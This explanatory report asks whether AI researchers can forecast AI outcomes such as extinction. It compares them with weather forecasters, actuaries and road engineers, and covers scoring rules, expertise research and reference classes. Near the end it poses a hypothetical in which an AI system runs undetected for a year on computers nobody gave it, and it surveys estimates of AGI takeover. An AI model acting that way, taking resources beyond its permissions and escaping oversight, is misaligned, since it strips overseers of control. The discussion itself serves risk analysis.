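# Can AI researchers forecast AI? Their authority compared with expertise on car crashes, rare accidents and new technologies

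## What is being compared, and how forecasts are scored

Governments, investors and journalists often ask the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) what it will do in the coming years. Some questions are modest, such as when a program will pass a particular exam, while others concern events that have never happened, including human extinction. The answers carry authority because they come from people who know the technology. How much authority they deserve depends partly on AI and partly on forecasting, an older subject with its own terms and methods of scoring.

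In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton compare forecasting an AI catastrophe with forecasting car accidents. An insurer can estimate how likely a driver is to have an accident from past accidents among similar drivers, such as those of the same city, age or type of car. Nobody can do this for a catastrophe caused by AI, because there have been none. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should not act on probabilities of AI extinction at all, which is much more contentious than the comparison.

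The question is whether knowing how AI works makes someone better than other people at predicting what AI will do. A mechanic knows far more about brakes than an actuary does, but anyone who wanted the probability of a crash next year would ask the actuary. AI researchers are roughly in the mechanic's position, except that for the most alarming questions about AI, there is no equivalent of the actuary to ask.

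### Three things an AI researcher might know

"Knowing about AI" covers several kinds of knowledge, which the example of truck driving helps distinguish. A researcher who works on self-driving vehicles knows how a current system turns camera images into steering, what data it was trained on and in what weather it fails. This is knowledge of existing machines, and researchers surely have more of it than outsiders.

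A *capability forecast* predicts what AI systems will be able to do, such as the year in which a machine will be able to drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person. An *impact forecast* predicts what AI will do to the world, such as how many truck drivers will have lost their jobs by that year. The number of lost jobs depends on the machine, but also on traffic law, insurance terms, drivers' wages and the price of a new truck, which a degree in machine learning doesn't cover.

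The largest survey of AI researchers so far makes the same division in its questions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. When asking about occupations such as truck driving, they told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." They separated the two even more strictly for single tasks, counting a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a system to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory would want to. They report the answers about AI's effects on society separately.

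Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting, and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's development. They still consider researchers to be among the people best placed to make educated guesses, because researchers know the technology and have watched it develop. Both points could well be true, and their relative importance may depend on the forecast. Technical knowledge probably helps most with a capability forecast for next year and least with an impact forecast for 2060, though this would need to be tested.

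A forecast can be right about what AI will be able to do without settling what effects it will have. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from Metaculus, a public website where anyone can post probabilities for future events. One question there is whether machines will reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. The question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so that the answer can be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI will very probably pass, but they don't think this matters much for policy, because exam results can't even be used to predict whether AI will replace workers. Effects on work or military spending are closer to what most people worry about than exam scores are, but they are harder to define and measure.

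### The vocabulary of forecasting

The insurer's collection of similar drivers is a *reference class*, the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to use in estimating its probability. The *base rate* is how often an event has occurred within a reference class. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 comparable drivers had an accident last year. The base rate would then be 5% a year. The same woman belongs to several possible classes, such as drivers in her city, drivers aged forty and owners of small vans. Each may have a different base rate, so the forecaster has to choose which class to use.

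An *unprecedented event* is an event of a kind that has never occurred, so it has no direct base rate. Human extinction through AI is one example, and a meltdown at a nuclear power station was another before the first one happened. A forecaster can still use the base rate of a more loosely related class of events, but the forecast's reliability then depends on whether the comparison is reasonable.

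This report often compares subject experts with superforecasters. A *subject expert* has research or professional knowledge of the field a question is about, such as a reactor engineer forecasting meltdowns or a machine-learning researcher forecasting AI. A *superforecaster* is a generalist chosen for measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, such as a retired accountant with no background in African politics who gave unusually accurate probabilities for African elections and hundreds of other questions.

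The name "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, opened to the public in 2011. Over four years, thousands of ordinary people answered about 500 questions, such as whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by 30 September 2011, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters Who Have Turned Future-Gazing Into a Science* (2021). The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led Good Judgment, the only team to meet the agency's accuracy requirements, and the superforecasters came from that team. The agency had not been looking for them, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*.

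A subject expert is someone who has studied or built something, while a superforecaster is someone whose past predictions have scored well. One person can be both, but an AI researcher can have a long and distinguished career without anyone ever scoring her predictions.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a weather forecaster gives rain a 20% chance on each of a hundred days, and it rains on about twenty of them, she is well calibrated at 20%. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain was more frequent when the forecaster gave higher probabilities, but it rained only half the time when the forecaster put the chance at 80% or more.

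Calibration alone is a fairly weak achievement. Someone who looks up how often it rains in January and forecasts that figure every January morning will be well calibrated over the years, but won't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities on the days when it does rain, and the standard scores reward both this and calibration.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

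By 1950 meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. One of the complaints Brier took up was that under a bad grading system, forecasters are tempted to work out which forecast will earn the best grade, which is often easier than predicting the weather. He wanted a score on which forecasters would do best by reporting what they believed.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions; lower is better. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero if the forecaster was certain and right, and negative otherwise, so higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reverses the sign of the logarithmic score so that lower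 is better, which does not change the rankings.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 60%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it does not happen, their scores are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.6² = 0.36. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 if the event happens, and 0.1 and 0.4 if it does not.

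| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, forecast of 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Brier score, forecast of 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Logarithmic score, forecast of 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| Logarithmic score, forecast of 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 |

Under either rule the bolder forecaster gains a little from being right and loses a lot from being wrong. The rules part company near certainty. A Brier score can never be worse than 1, whereas the logarithmic score has no floor. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* works through the case of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%: she gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses a further 2.3 if it does not. Someone who says 0% and then sees the event happen scores minus infinity, and no later success can repair that. (Metaculus avoids the embarrassment by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.)

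*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that a forecaster's total logarithmic score measures how probable she considered all the outcomes that occurred, taken together. This is because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If two unrelated events both happen, a forecaster who gave each of them 90% in effect gave the pair 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, while one who gave each 60% gave the pair 36%.

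Both rules are *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating what she really believes. Metaculus gives an example of a rule that isn't proper, in which the score is the probability given to the correct outcome. When forecasting the chance of rolling a six with a fair die, the honest answer, about 17%, scores 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the logarithmic score the honest answer does best, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the 5% answer.

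For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster says p, her score will on average be

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, and it vanishes when p equals q.

A proper scoring rule gives the best score, on average, to a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. If the two forecasters in the table repeated their 90% and 60% forecasts on a hundred events and 76 happened, the one who said 90% would have the better average Brier score (0.202 against 0.208) but the worse average logarithmic score (−0.63 against −0.61). This has some practical importance because Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, while Metaculus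 uses the logarithmic score. Which forecaster is "more accurate" can therefore depend on the rule chosen and how heavily it penalizes overconfidence.

### Why a score needs something to stand beside it

No forecaster can reduce the second term in the algebra, q(1 − q). It is 0.25 for an event with an even chance and about 0.01 for an event with a 1% chance. So someone who knows that a coin is fair gets an average Brier score of 0.25 when forecasting its flips, while someone who always says "1%" for a certain sort of rare accident may get 0.01 without knowing anything else about it. The lower score reflects an easier set of questions. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a World Meteorological Organization guide to grading forecasts, warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without real skill.

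The remedy is to compare the forecast with a simple alternative on the same questions. Brier did this with ten rain forecasts, which scored about 0.10 on the modern scale. (His own numbers are twice as large because he counted the errors on rain and on no rain separately.) It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. The actual forecasts' error was a little less than half of that. The comparison slightly favours the constant forecast, because nobody knew beforehand that it would rain three times out of ten.

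WMO reserves the word *skill* for this kind of relative accuracy, and lists the usual unskilled forecasts to compare against: chance, the long-run average for the place and season, and persistence, which is the forecast that nothing will change. Persistence is a reasonable baseline for tomorrow's weather but often a weak one for AI capabilities. If scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) have risen every year, almost anybody can beat a forecast that next year's best score will equal this year's, so a researcher who does so has shown little. A forecast that continues the recent trend is harder to beat, and making one requires no knowledge of AI. To show that knowing how AI works is an advantage, a researcher would have to beat the trend forecast, and also well-informed people who do not build AI, on the same questions and at the same date.

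The forecasting sites have comparisons of this sort built in. On Metaculus, a "baseline" score compares a forecaster with someone who gives every outcome the same probability (50% on a yes-or-no question). A "peer" score compares her with everyone else who answered the question, and the peer scores on any one question add up to zero. A high peer score is better evidence of skill, since a high baseline score may only mean that the questions were easy. But a peer score depends on how good the other participants were.

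Judging a forecaster takes many questions. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance may have been right even if it didn't happen, since such events fail to happen one time in ten. A judgement can be based on a *track record*, which is a forecaster's past predictions, stated clearly enough for others to check, together with their outcomes. A track record builds up quickly for rain and slowly for a *tail risk*, the risk of a very unlikely and very harmful outcome. Suppose one expert gives some disaster a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten, but after a decade without the disaster, their average Brier scores will differ by about 0.0001.

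## What expertise can mean for an event with no precedent

If ten years of scores can't show which of two experts is more accurate when they disagree tenfold about the chance of a disaster, anyone choosing between them needs other evidence, such as how they learned to judge such risks and whether anyone could have learned to. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning in firefighters, nurses, stockbrokers and auditors, and know a fair amount about when experience improves judgement and when it only increases confidence.

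### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein write that they expected to disagree about when to trust experts but ended up agreeing about most of it. Klein had studied fire crew commanders, who usually thought of one good course of action straight away and didn't compare it with others. Kahneman, by contrast, had used interviews and field tests to assess candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he could tell how well each candidate would do, but the training school's results showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

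Both think an expert's intuition deserves trust if she works in a regular environment and has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn its regularities. One of their examples is a group of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of signs, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of those in adults. Infections produce early signs, and the nurses had seen enough sick babies to learn them.

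A stock trader may have just as many years of practice, but there is probably much less for him to learn. If public information predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. An environment can still be regular when its outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, a good player can learn which bets are favourable, even though she will lose many of them.

Kahneman and Klein group long-term political forecasting with stock picking. They cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, and they attribute this to the task rather than to the specialists. If the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, but nobody can say how. This argument applies to forecasts over decades, not to questions that are resolved within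 a year, like the one about Robert Mugabe.

Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked". His best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often predicted that patients on his ward would develop typhoid. The doctor checked them by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, so experience made him more confident without making him better at diagnosis.

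Research on experts had produced contradictory findings for years. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) suggested that this was because researchers had studied different kinds of work. Those who studied decisions had mostly examined experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had preferred static subjects such as physics. According to Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. The successful groups tended to work on predictable problems, get good feedback, and judge things that stayed the same while they judged them.

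Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be very good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think that most professions have it. But the auditor may feel equally sure of herself in both tasks. People tend to be confident when their information fits together well, even if the information is poor, and they can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill.

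### The weather forecaster, the actuary and the AI researcher

A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out the next day whether she was right, hundreds of times a year. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that forecasters predicted temperature and precipitation very accurately, about as well as a simple statistical formula did. Their accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters. Forecasters have less success with hail. So what someone is forecasting may be a better guide to their accuracy than who they are.

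An actuary can rely mostly on a formula rather than intuition. Formulas generally predict at least as well as professionals do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which mechanical prediction was more accurate in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in 8. But a formula needs many similar cases, an outcome that people can measure reliably, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon, all of which car insurance has.

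An AI researcher is in a reasonably good position to predict how the next model will perform. She has seen many earlier models, and her laboratory tests each new one, so she learns within months whether she was right. Conditions change faster for her than for the actuary, since a new training method can make old patterns unreliable. The feedback is also of little use unless she writes her predictions down beforehand. Still, people who make such predictions for years probably learn something from it.

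The same researcher has had no practice in predicting a catastrophe caused by AI. Nobody has seen one, so nobody knows which signs would come before it. The feedback she does get may also be wicked in Hogarth's sense. If she warns of a dangerous fault and the laboratory fixes it, the result looks the same as if she had been wrong. A colleague who dismisses the risk will seem right for as long as no catastrophe happens.

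An AI researcher's success at predicting the next model could make her overconfident about longer-term questions. Kahneman and Klein observe that finance professionals and intelligence analysts often get good feedback on short-term judgements, but only delayed, sparse and ambiguous feedback on long-term ones. They then carry their confidence in the short-term judgements over to the long-term ones. A researcher who has predicted the last five models correctly has some reason to trust her forecast of the sixth, but little reason to trust her forecast about human extinction.

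Whether an AI researcher counts as an expert on extinction depends on the definition. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* defines expertise partly by superior, reproducible performance, and notes that some researchers rely on credentials or colleagues' opinions instead. Many people qualify as experts on AI extinction by reputation, but no one qualifies by performance.

### How a layperson might choose

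Philosophers have long asked how a layperson can tell which experts to trust. Plato's Socrates wondered whether an ordinary man could tell a real doctor from an impostor. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and doesn't know enough to judge between them. He asks whether she can have good reasons for believing one of them without becoming an expert herself.

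Goldman thinks facts about a speaker can give us reasons to believe him. Suppose you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the cars going past. You might believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. A juror can check eyewitnesses in a similar way, by finding out whether they were at the scene and how good their eyesight is. For Goldman, intellectual experts must have a substantial body of true beliefs about their subject, more than most people have, and be able to use it to answer new questions. A reputation is not enough. AI researchers know a great deal about existing systems, but they may all lack a basis for judging the question of extinction.

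Philosophers often treat a track record as the best test of an expert, and Huang, in *Track Records*, counts Goldman among them. A layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but she can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. The test works only once someone can check the outcome, and nobody could ever check a prediction of human extinction. A good record on other subjects is a weak substitute. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe him, because skill at forecasting elections is unlikely to extend to alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate that, for very rare events, exposing a forecaster who always exaggerates the risk would take an impractical number of forecasts.

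Deferring to the experts whom other experts respect can also make a group less accurate. Huang simulated a community of scientists who were estimating the bias of the same coin and could see how well everyone else had predicted the tosses so far. In one version the scientists relied only on their own tosses, and in another they also averaged in the opinions of the colleagues with the best records. The second community settled too early on the views of a few, which left it less accurate and worse at recognizing its best members. These scientists had complete and correct track records to go on, which is much more than AI forecasters have for extinction.

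Something similar might happen with guesses about extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a prominent thinker who puts some risk at 5%. Others read this and move their estimates towards it, and before long 5% is the moderate view. A newcomer would see wide agreement among experts and have no way of knowing that it all came from one guess.

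The layperson could instead try to judge the question herself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this approach extremely unpromising because she lacks the experts' training. That is a good objection for cancer treatment, but it has less force if the experts have no special evidence, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe is the case for human extinction from AI.

### Three ways to justify a probability

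Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, a reliable model of how the event comes about, or her own judgement. They argue that each of these fails for human extinction caused by AI.

They consider the classes of past cases that people have proposed, such as extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. They think none of these gives any information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster would need to know.

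Experts can sometimes use a model to estimate the probability of an event that has no precedent. No human has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, for example, but scientists can estimate the chance of one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size rises, so they can extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record. They use data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions from physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. They can then estimate the probability of an impact at least that large.

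The method depends on the physics, as titotal shows by applying a similar one to terrorism. Researchers had collected data on more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and the frequency of attacks. If that relationship continued up to an attack that killed everyone, the chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years would be 3 in a billion. But titotal doesn't take this figure seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation needs another seven. A very slight downward curve in the line would make the answer a thousand times smaller. The slope also changed a good deal during the fifty years, and nothing in human behaviour keeps it fixed.

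AI is more like terrorism than like asteroids in this respect. The best-known models predict when AI might match human abilities by assuming that it would need about as much computation as a human brain, and then assuming how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far less secure than those behind asteroid forecasts, and point out that they don't address whether people could control AI. A reader commenting on their essay adds that one can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact as if people would do nothing about it, and then decide whether to build defences. AI has no such baseline, because without human activity there would be no AI, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

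The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who relies on it still needs past cases or a model, and is only spared from explaining how she used them. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI made this way vary widely. In the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median AI expert said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. The wording of the question can matter even more than who answers it. titotal quotes a survey in which college graduates put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 2%. When the researchers later gave them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X", the median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Specialists may well be harder to sway than these members of the public, but people whose answers can move that far seem unlikely to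 be reporting a probability they already had in mind.

### Replies, and how far reference classes disagree

The weakest point in the argument is the claim that human extinction from AI has no reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that this is a matter of degree. Tetlock relies on loose similarities even for events that seem unique. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had done so. But a Greek exit could be seen as a failed negotiation, a state withdrawing from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, and all of these had happened before. A forecaster can take a rate from each class and look for an estimate that reconciles them.

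Zach Freitas-Groff tried this for AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, he collected reference classes for the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's) would cause human extinction. Depending on how he combined and interpreted them, he got anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 by 2070. His averages for a fifty-year period show where the spread comes from:

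| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff counted | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Other species that died out | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Inventions that ended humanity (none) | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Products with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Extrapolated chance of an incident killing 8 billion people | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

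The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest, and the choice of what to count within a single class matters almost as much. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests an average of 50% if humans are the only relevant example of a newly intelligent species. But there are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. If all eight count as intelligent, the same extinctions give an average of about 6%, and if all 450 or so primate species count, they give 0.1%.

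The inventions have a different problem. None has ended humanity, so the observed rate is zero, and nobody would be around to record any other result. Freitas-Groff gets a positive number by starting from a standard assumption about unknown probabilities and updating it on the evidence. (The assumption is a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5.) After n harmless inventions, the estimated chance that the next one is fatal is

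0.5 / (n + 1).

With ten earlier inventions this comes to 4.5%, and with a hundred to 0.5%, so the estimate depends on what counts as a threatening invention. It also depends heavily on the starting assumption, or prior, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges. Someone who starts by treating every probability as equally likely would use 1/(n + 2) instead and get 8.3% after ten inventions.

Critics call this sort of exchange "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps responding with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that one can at least see which class a person must be relying on to reach a high or low number. That seems right, and identifying those classes is probably the best use of the exercise, but it is a very weak way to find the probability itself. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate of car accident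 risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data she uses. Freitas-Groff's estimates for AI extinction vary by a factor of more than 1,600, so even if the two cases differ only in degree, the difference is very large.

A separate reply is that one may always state a probability, however unusual the event. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended this view, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree, but they object to governments acting on these particular numbers. Alexander also argues that a rough number is often better than none. Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten and less than a trillion, and can share some of that knowledge by guessing. titotal accepts this but thinks extinction is a harder case, because common sense narrows Tanzania's population to about five orders of magnitude, whereas a probability can be as small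 as you like, so a guess can be wrong by almost any factor.

Stating a number also helps people see how much they disagree, even if the number is inaccurate. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the label for a probability about a thousand times lower. They tell the story to show how differently people interpret the same number. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, the disagreement would not have been apparent.

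### What follows from not knowing

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can estimate the risk, it doesn't follow that the risk is low, as another reader commented under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Narayanan and Kapoor also say there that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This is also a forecast about AI extinction, and it is based on no more past cases than the forecasts they reject.

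Their defence is that the burden of proof falls on people who want governments to restrict others' freedom. Those people must justify the estimates they rely on, and people who don't want restrictions needn't justify anything. That may be a good rule for a liberal democracy, but it only settles who has to argue first, not how likely the disaster is. A rule that put the burden on whoever creates a new danger, for instance, would give the opposite default.

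Ignorance can just as easily lead someone to overestimate a risk. titotal describes a man called Ed who is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a major eruption in the next fifty years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ed in effect assumed that anything he didn't understand had at least a 1 in 20 chance of happening. Someone who can't estimate a risk has no more reason to say 5% than zero. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and their reader asks that the policies also help if it were high. The reader's test is harder to pass, but a government that didn't know the risk would seem to have no reason to apply only one of them.

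### What a subject expert can still contribute

An AI researcher who can't give a trustworthy probability of catastrophe may still know a lot that bears on it, such as the mechanisms that could cause one. Some forecasters in the XPT speculated that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet, because computers run faster in the cold. A hardware engineer can say whether the cold would speed up a data centre enough to matter. Klein's premortem is a method for drawing out this kind of knowledge. The members of a team imagine that their project has already ended in disaster, and each spends two minutes writing down why, without having to estimate how likely any of the reasons are.

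An expert can also work out which steps would have to happen before a catastrophe could, but turning those steps into a probability is harder. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. titotal recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. Silver probably went wrong by ignoring that surviving one stage made Trump more likely to survive the next.

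The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, each with a 50% chance. If the steps are unrelated, the chance of all four is about 6%. But if each later step has a 90% chance in worlds where the first step happens, the chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 36%. Two researchers could therefore agree that each step has a 50% chance and still differ sixfold on the total because they disagree about how the steps are connected. A list of steps also covers only one route to the disaster, so a researcher who overlooks the others will underestimate the total risk.

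Experts may be most useful in noticing early signs. Kahneman and Klein count recognizing an abnormal situation as a mark of real expertise. A good physician can tell that a case fits no familiar illness long before she knows what it is. Someone who has watched hundreds of AI systems in training is well placed to notice when one behaves unlike the others, even if she couldn't have predicted the behavior and can't say where it will lead.

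Outsiders can also score forecasts of early signs. Suppose two researchers agree that a catastrophe can't happen unless an AI system first runs undetected for a year on computers that nobody gave it. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the chance of this step at 60%. The other says 0.01% and 2%. If the step happens, each has to divide their estimate for catastrophe by their estimate for the step, which raises the chance of catastrophe to about 17% and 0.5%. Their disagreement shrinks from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of about 33. The sceptic also gets a logarithmic score of −3.9 on the step, compared with −0.5 for the other researcher, where scores closer to zero are better. If the deadline passes and the step hasn't happened, the sceptic scores −0.02 and the other −0.92. All of this assumes that the step is necessary, and on that question the researchers' knowledge of how AI systems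 work deserves much more weight than their estimates of extinction do.

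## Car crashes: forecasting from millions of past cases

Car crashes are far easier to forecast than human extinction, because so many have already happened. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organization RAND, reports that crashes on American roads caused 2.3 million reported injuries and 32,719 deaths in 2013. Anyone forecasting the crashes on a road can use records from thousands of similar roads, and will find out within a year or so how good the forecast was.

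### How to forecast the crashes on one road

An engineer estimating crashes on a stretch of road starts with a regression, an equation that summarizes the records of many similar roads. The *Highway Safety Manual*, published by the association of American state highway departments, has one for ordinary two-lane rural roads that predicts about 0.73 crashes per million miles driven. If 15,000 vehicles a day travel half a mile of such a road, they drive about 2.7 million miles on it in a year, so the equation predicts 2 crashes. The engineer then adjusts this number for narrow lanes, sharp curves and other features.

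Now suppose there were 8 crashes on that half mile last year. The regression takes no account of anything peculiar to this road, while the local record is a single year's count and partly a matter of luck. The empirical Bayes method combines them. Hauer, Harwood and colleagues, in *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method*, wrote a tutorial on it for road engineers, and the *Highway Safety Manual* uses it too. The estimate is a weighted average:

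estimate = w × predicted count + (1 − w) × observed count,

where w = 1/(1 + k × predicted count).

The number k measures how much long-run crash rates differ among similar sites. If the rates were all the same, k would be 0, w would be 1, and the engineer would ignore the local record as luck. For this half mile, the manual's k is about 0.5, so w = 1/(1 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.5, and the estimate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 crashes a year.

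The weight depends on two reasons why counts vary between sites. Sites with the same true rate still have different counts by chance, and for crashes the variance due to chance is about equal to the expected count, here 2. True rates also vary, perhaps because one road has a hidden driveway or a bar at the end of it. This adds a variance of k times the square of the expected count, or 0.5 × 4 = 2. Real differences therefore make up half of the total variance, so the engineer moves halfway from the prediction to the record. If the same rates continued for ten years, with 20 crashes predicted and 80 observed, w would fall to 1/11 and the estimate would be about 7.5 crashes a year, because chance alone is unlikely to keep the count that high for so long.

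The statistician still has to make choices. Hauer's *Overdispersion in modelling accidents on road sections and in empirical bayes estimation* shows that using the same k for every stretch of road gives very short stretches too much influence on the regression and long ones too little. Even a lifelong driver could fail to notice this kind of mistake. The manual's equation for rural roads uses a smaller k for longer stretches.

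### Regression to the mean

An estimate of 5 means the road will probably have fewer crashes next year than the 8 it had last year, even if nobody changes anything. This is regression to the mean. An unusually bad year is usually due partly to bad luck, which probably won't happen again.

Suppose a county has 1,000 junctions, each with a true rate of 2 crashes a year. In any one year, about 53 of them will have 5 or more crashes by chance, with an average of 5.4. If the county puts up warning signs at those 53 junctions and the signs have no effect, the average there will still fall to about 2 the next year, a drop of 63%. The official who chose the junctions would have good reason to feel that his signs worked, much as the typhoid doctor had good reason to trust his diagnoses.

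The engineer can avoid this by comparing the number of crashes after a change with the empirical Bayes estimate of how many would have happened without it. If the half-mile road gets a new sign and then has 5 crashes in a year, that matches the estimate.

### What the records can and can't predict

An insurer can forecast very accurately how many accidents a large group of drivers will have. If each of 100,000 drivers has a 5% chance of an accident next year, and their accidents are unrelated, the insurer should expect 5,000 accidents and will usually be off by less than 140. It can't predict which drivers will have an accident, let alone on which day. The best available forecast for any one driver may be a 5% chance, and nearly all the drivers given that forecast will have no accident.

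Accidents aren't entirely unrelated, though, because some causes, such as a hard winter or a change in how people drive, affect everybody at once. Even with millions of past cases, crash rates are therefore hard to predict a decade ahead. There were 3.35 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 1976, 1.73 in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock attributed much of the fall since 1994 to better vehicle design and thought it could continue. A forecaster who extended the 1994–2013 trend would have predicted about 0.83 for 2024. The actual rate was 1.20, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. At the current mileage, the difference is about 12,000 deaths a year.

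### Drivers, designers and statisticians

Most drivers, even experienced ones, get almost no feedback on how likely they are to hurt someone. At the rates Kalra and Paddock give, there is one reported injury for every 1.3 million miles of driving, and a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than a century to cover that distance. A careless driver can therefore go decades without an injury and conclude that she drives well.

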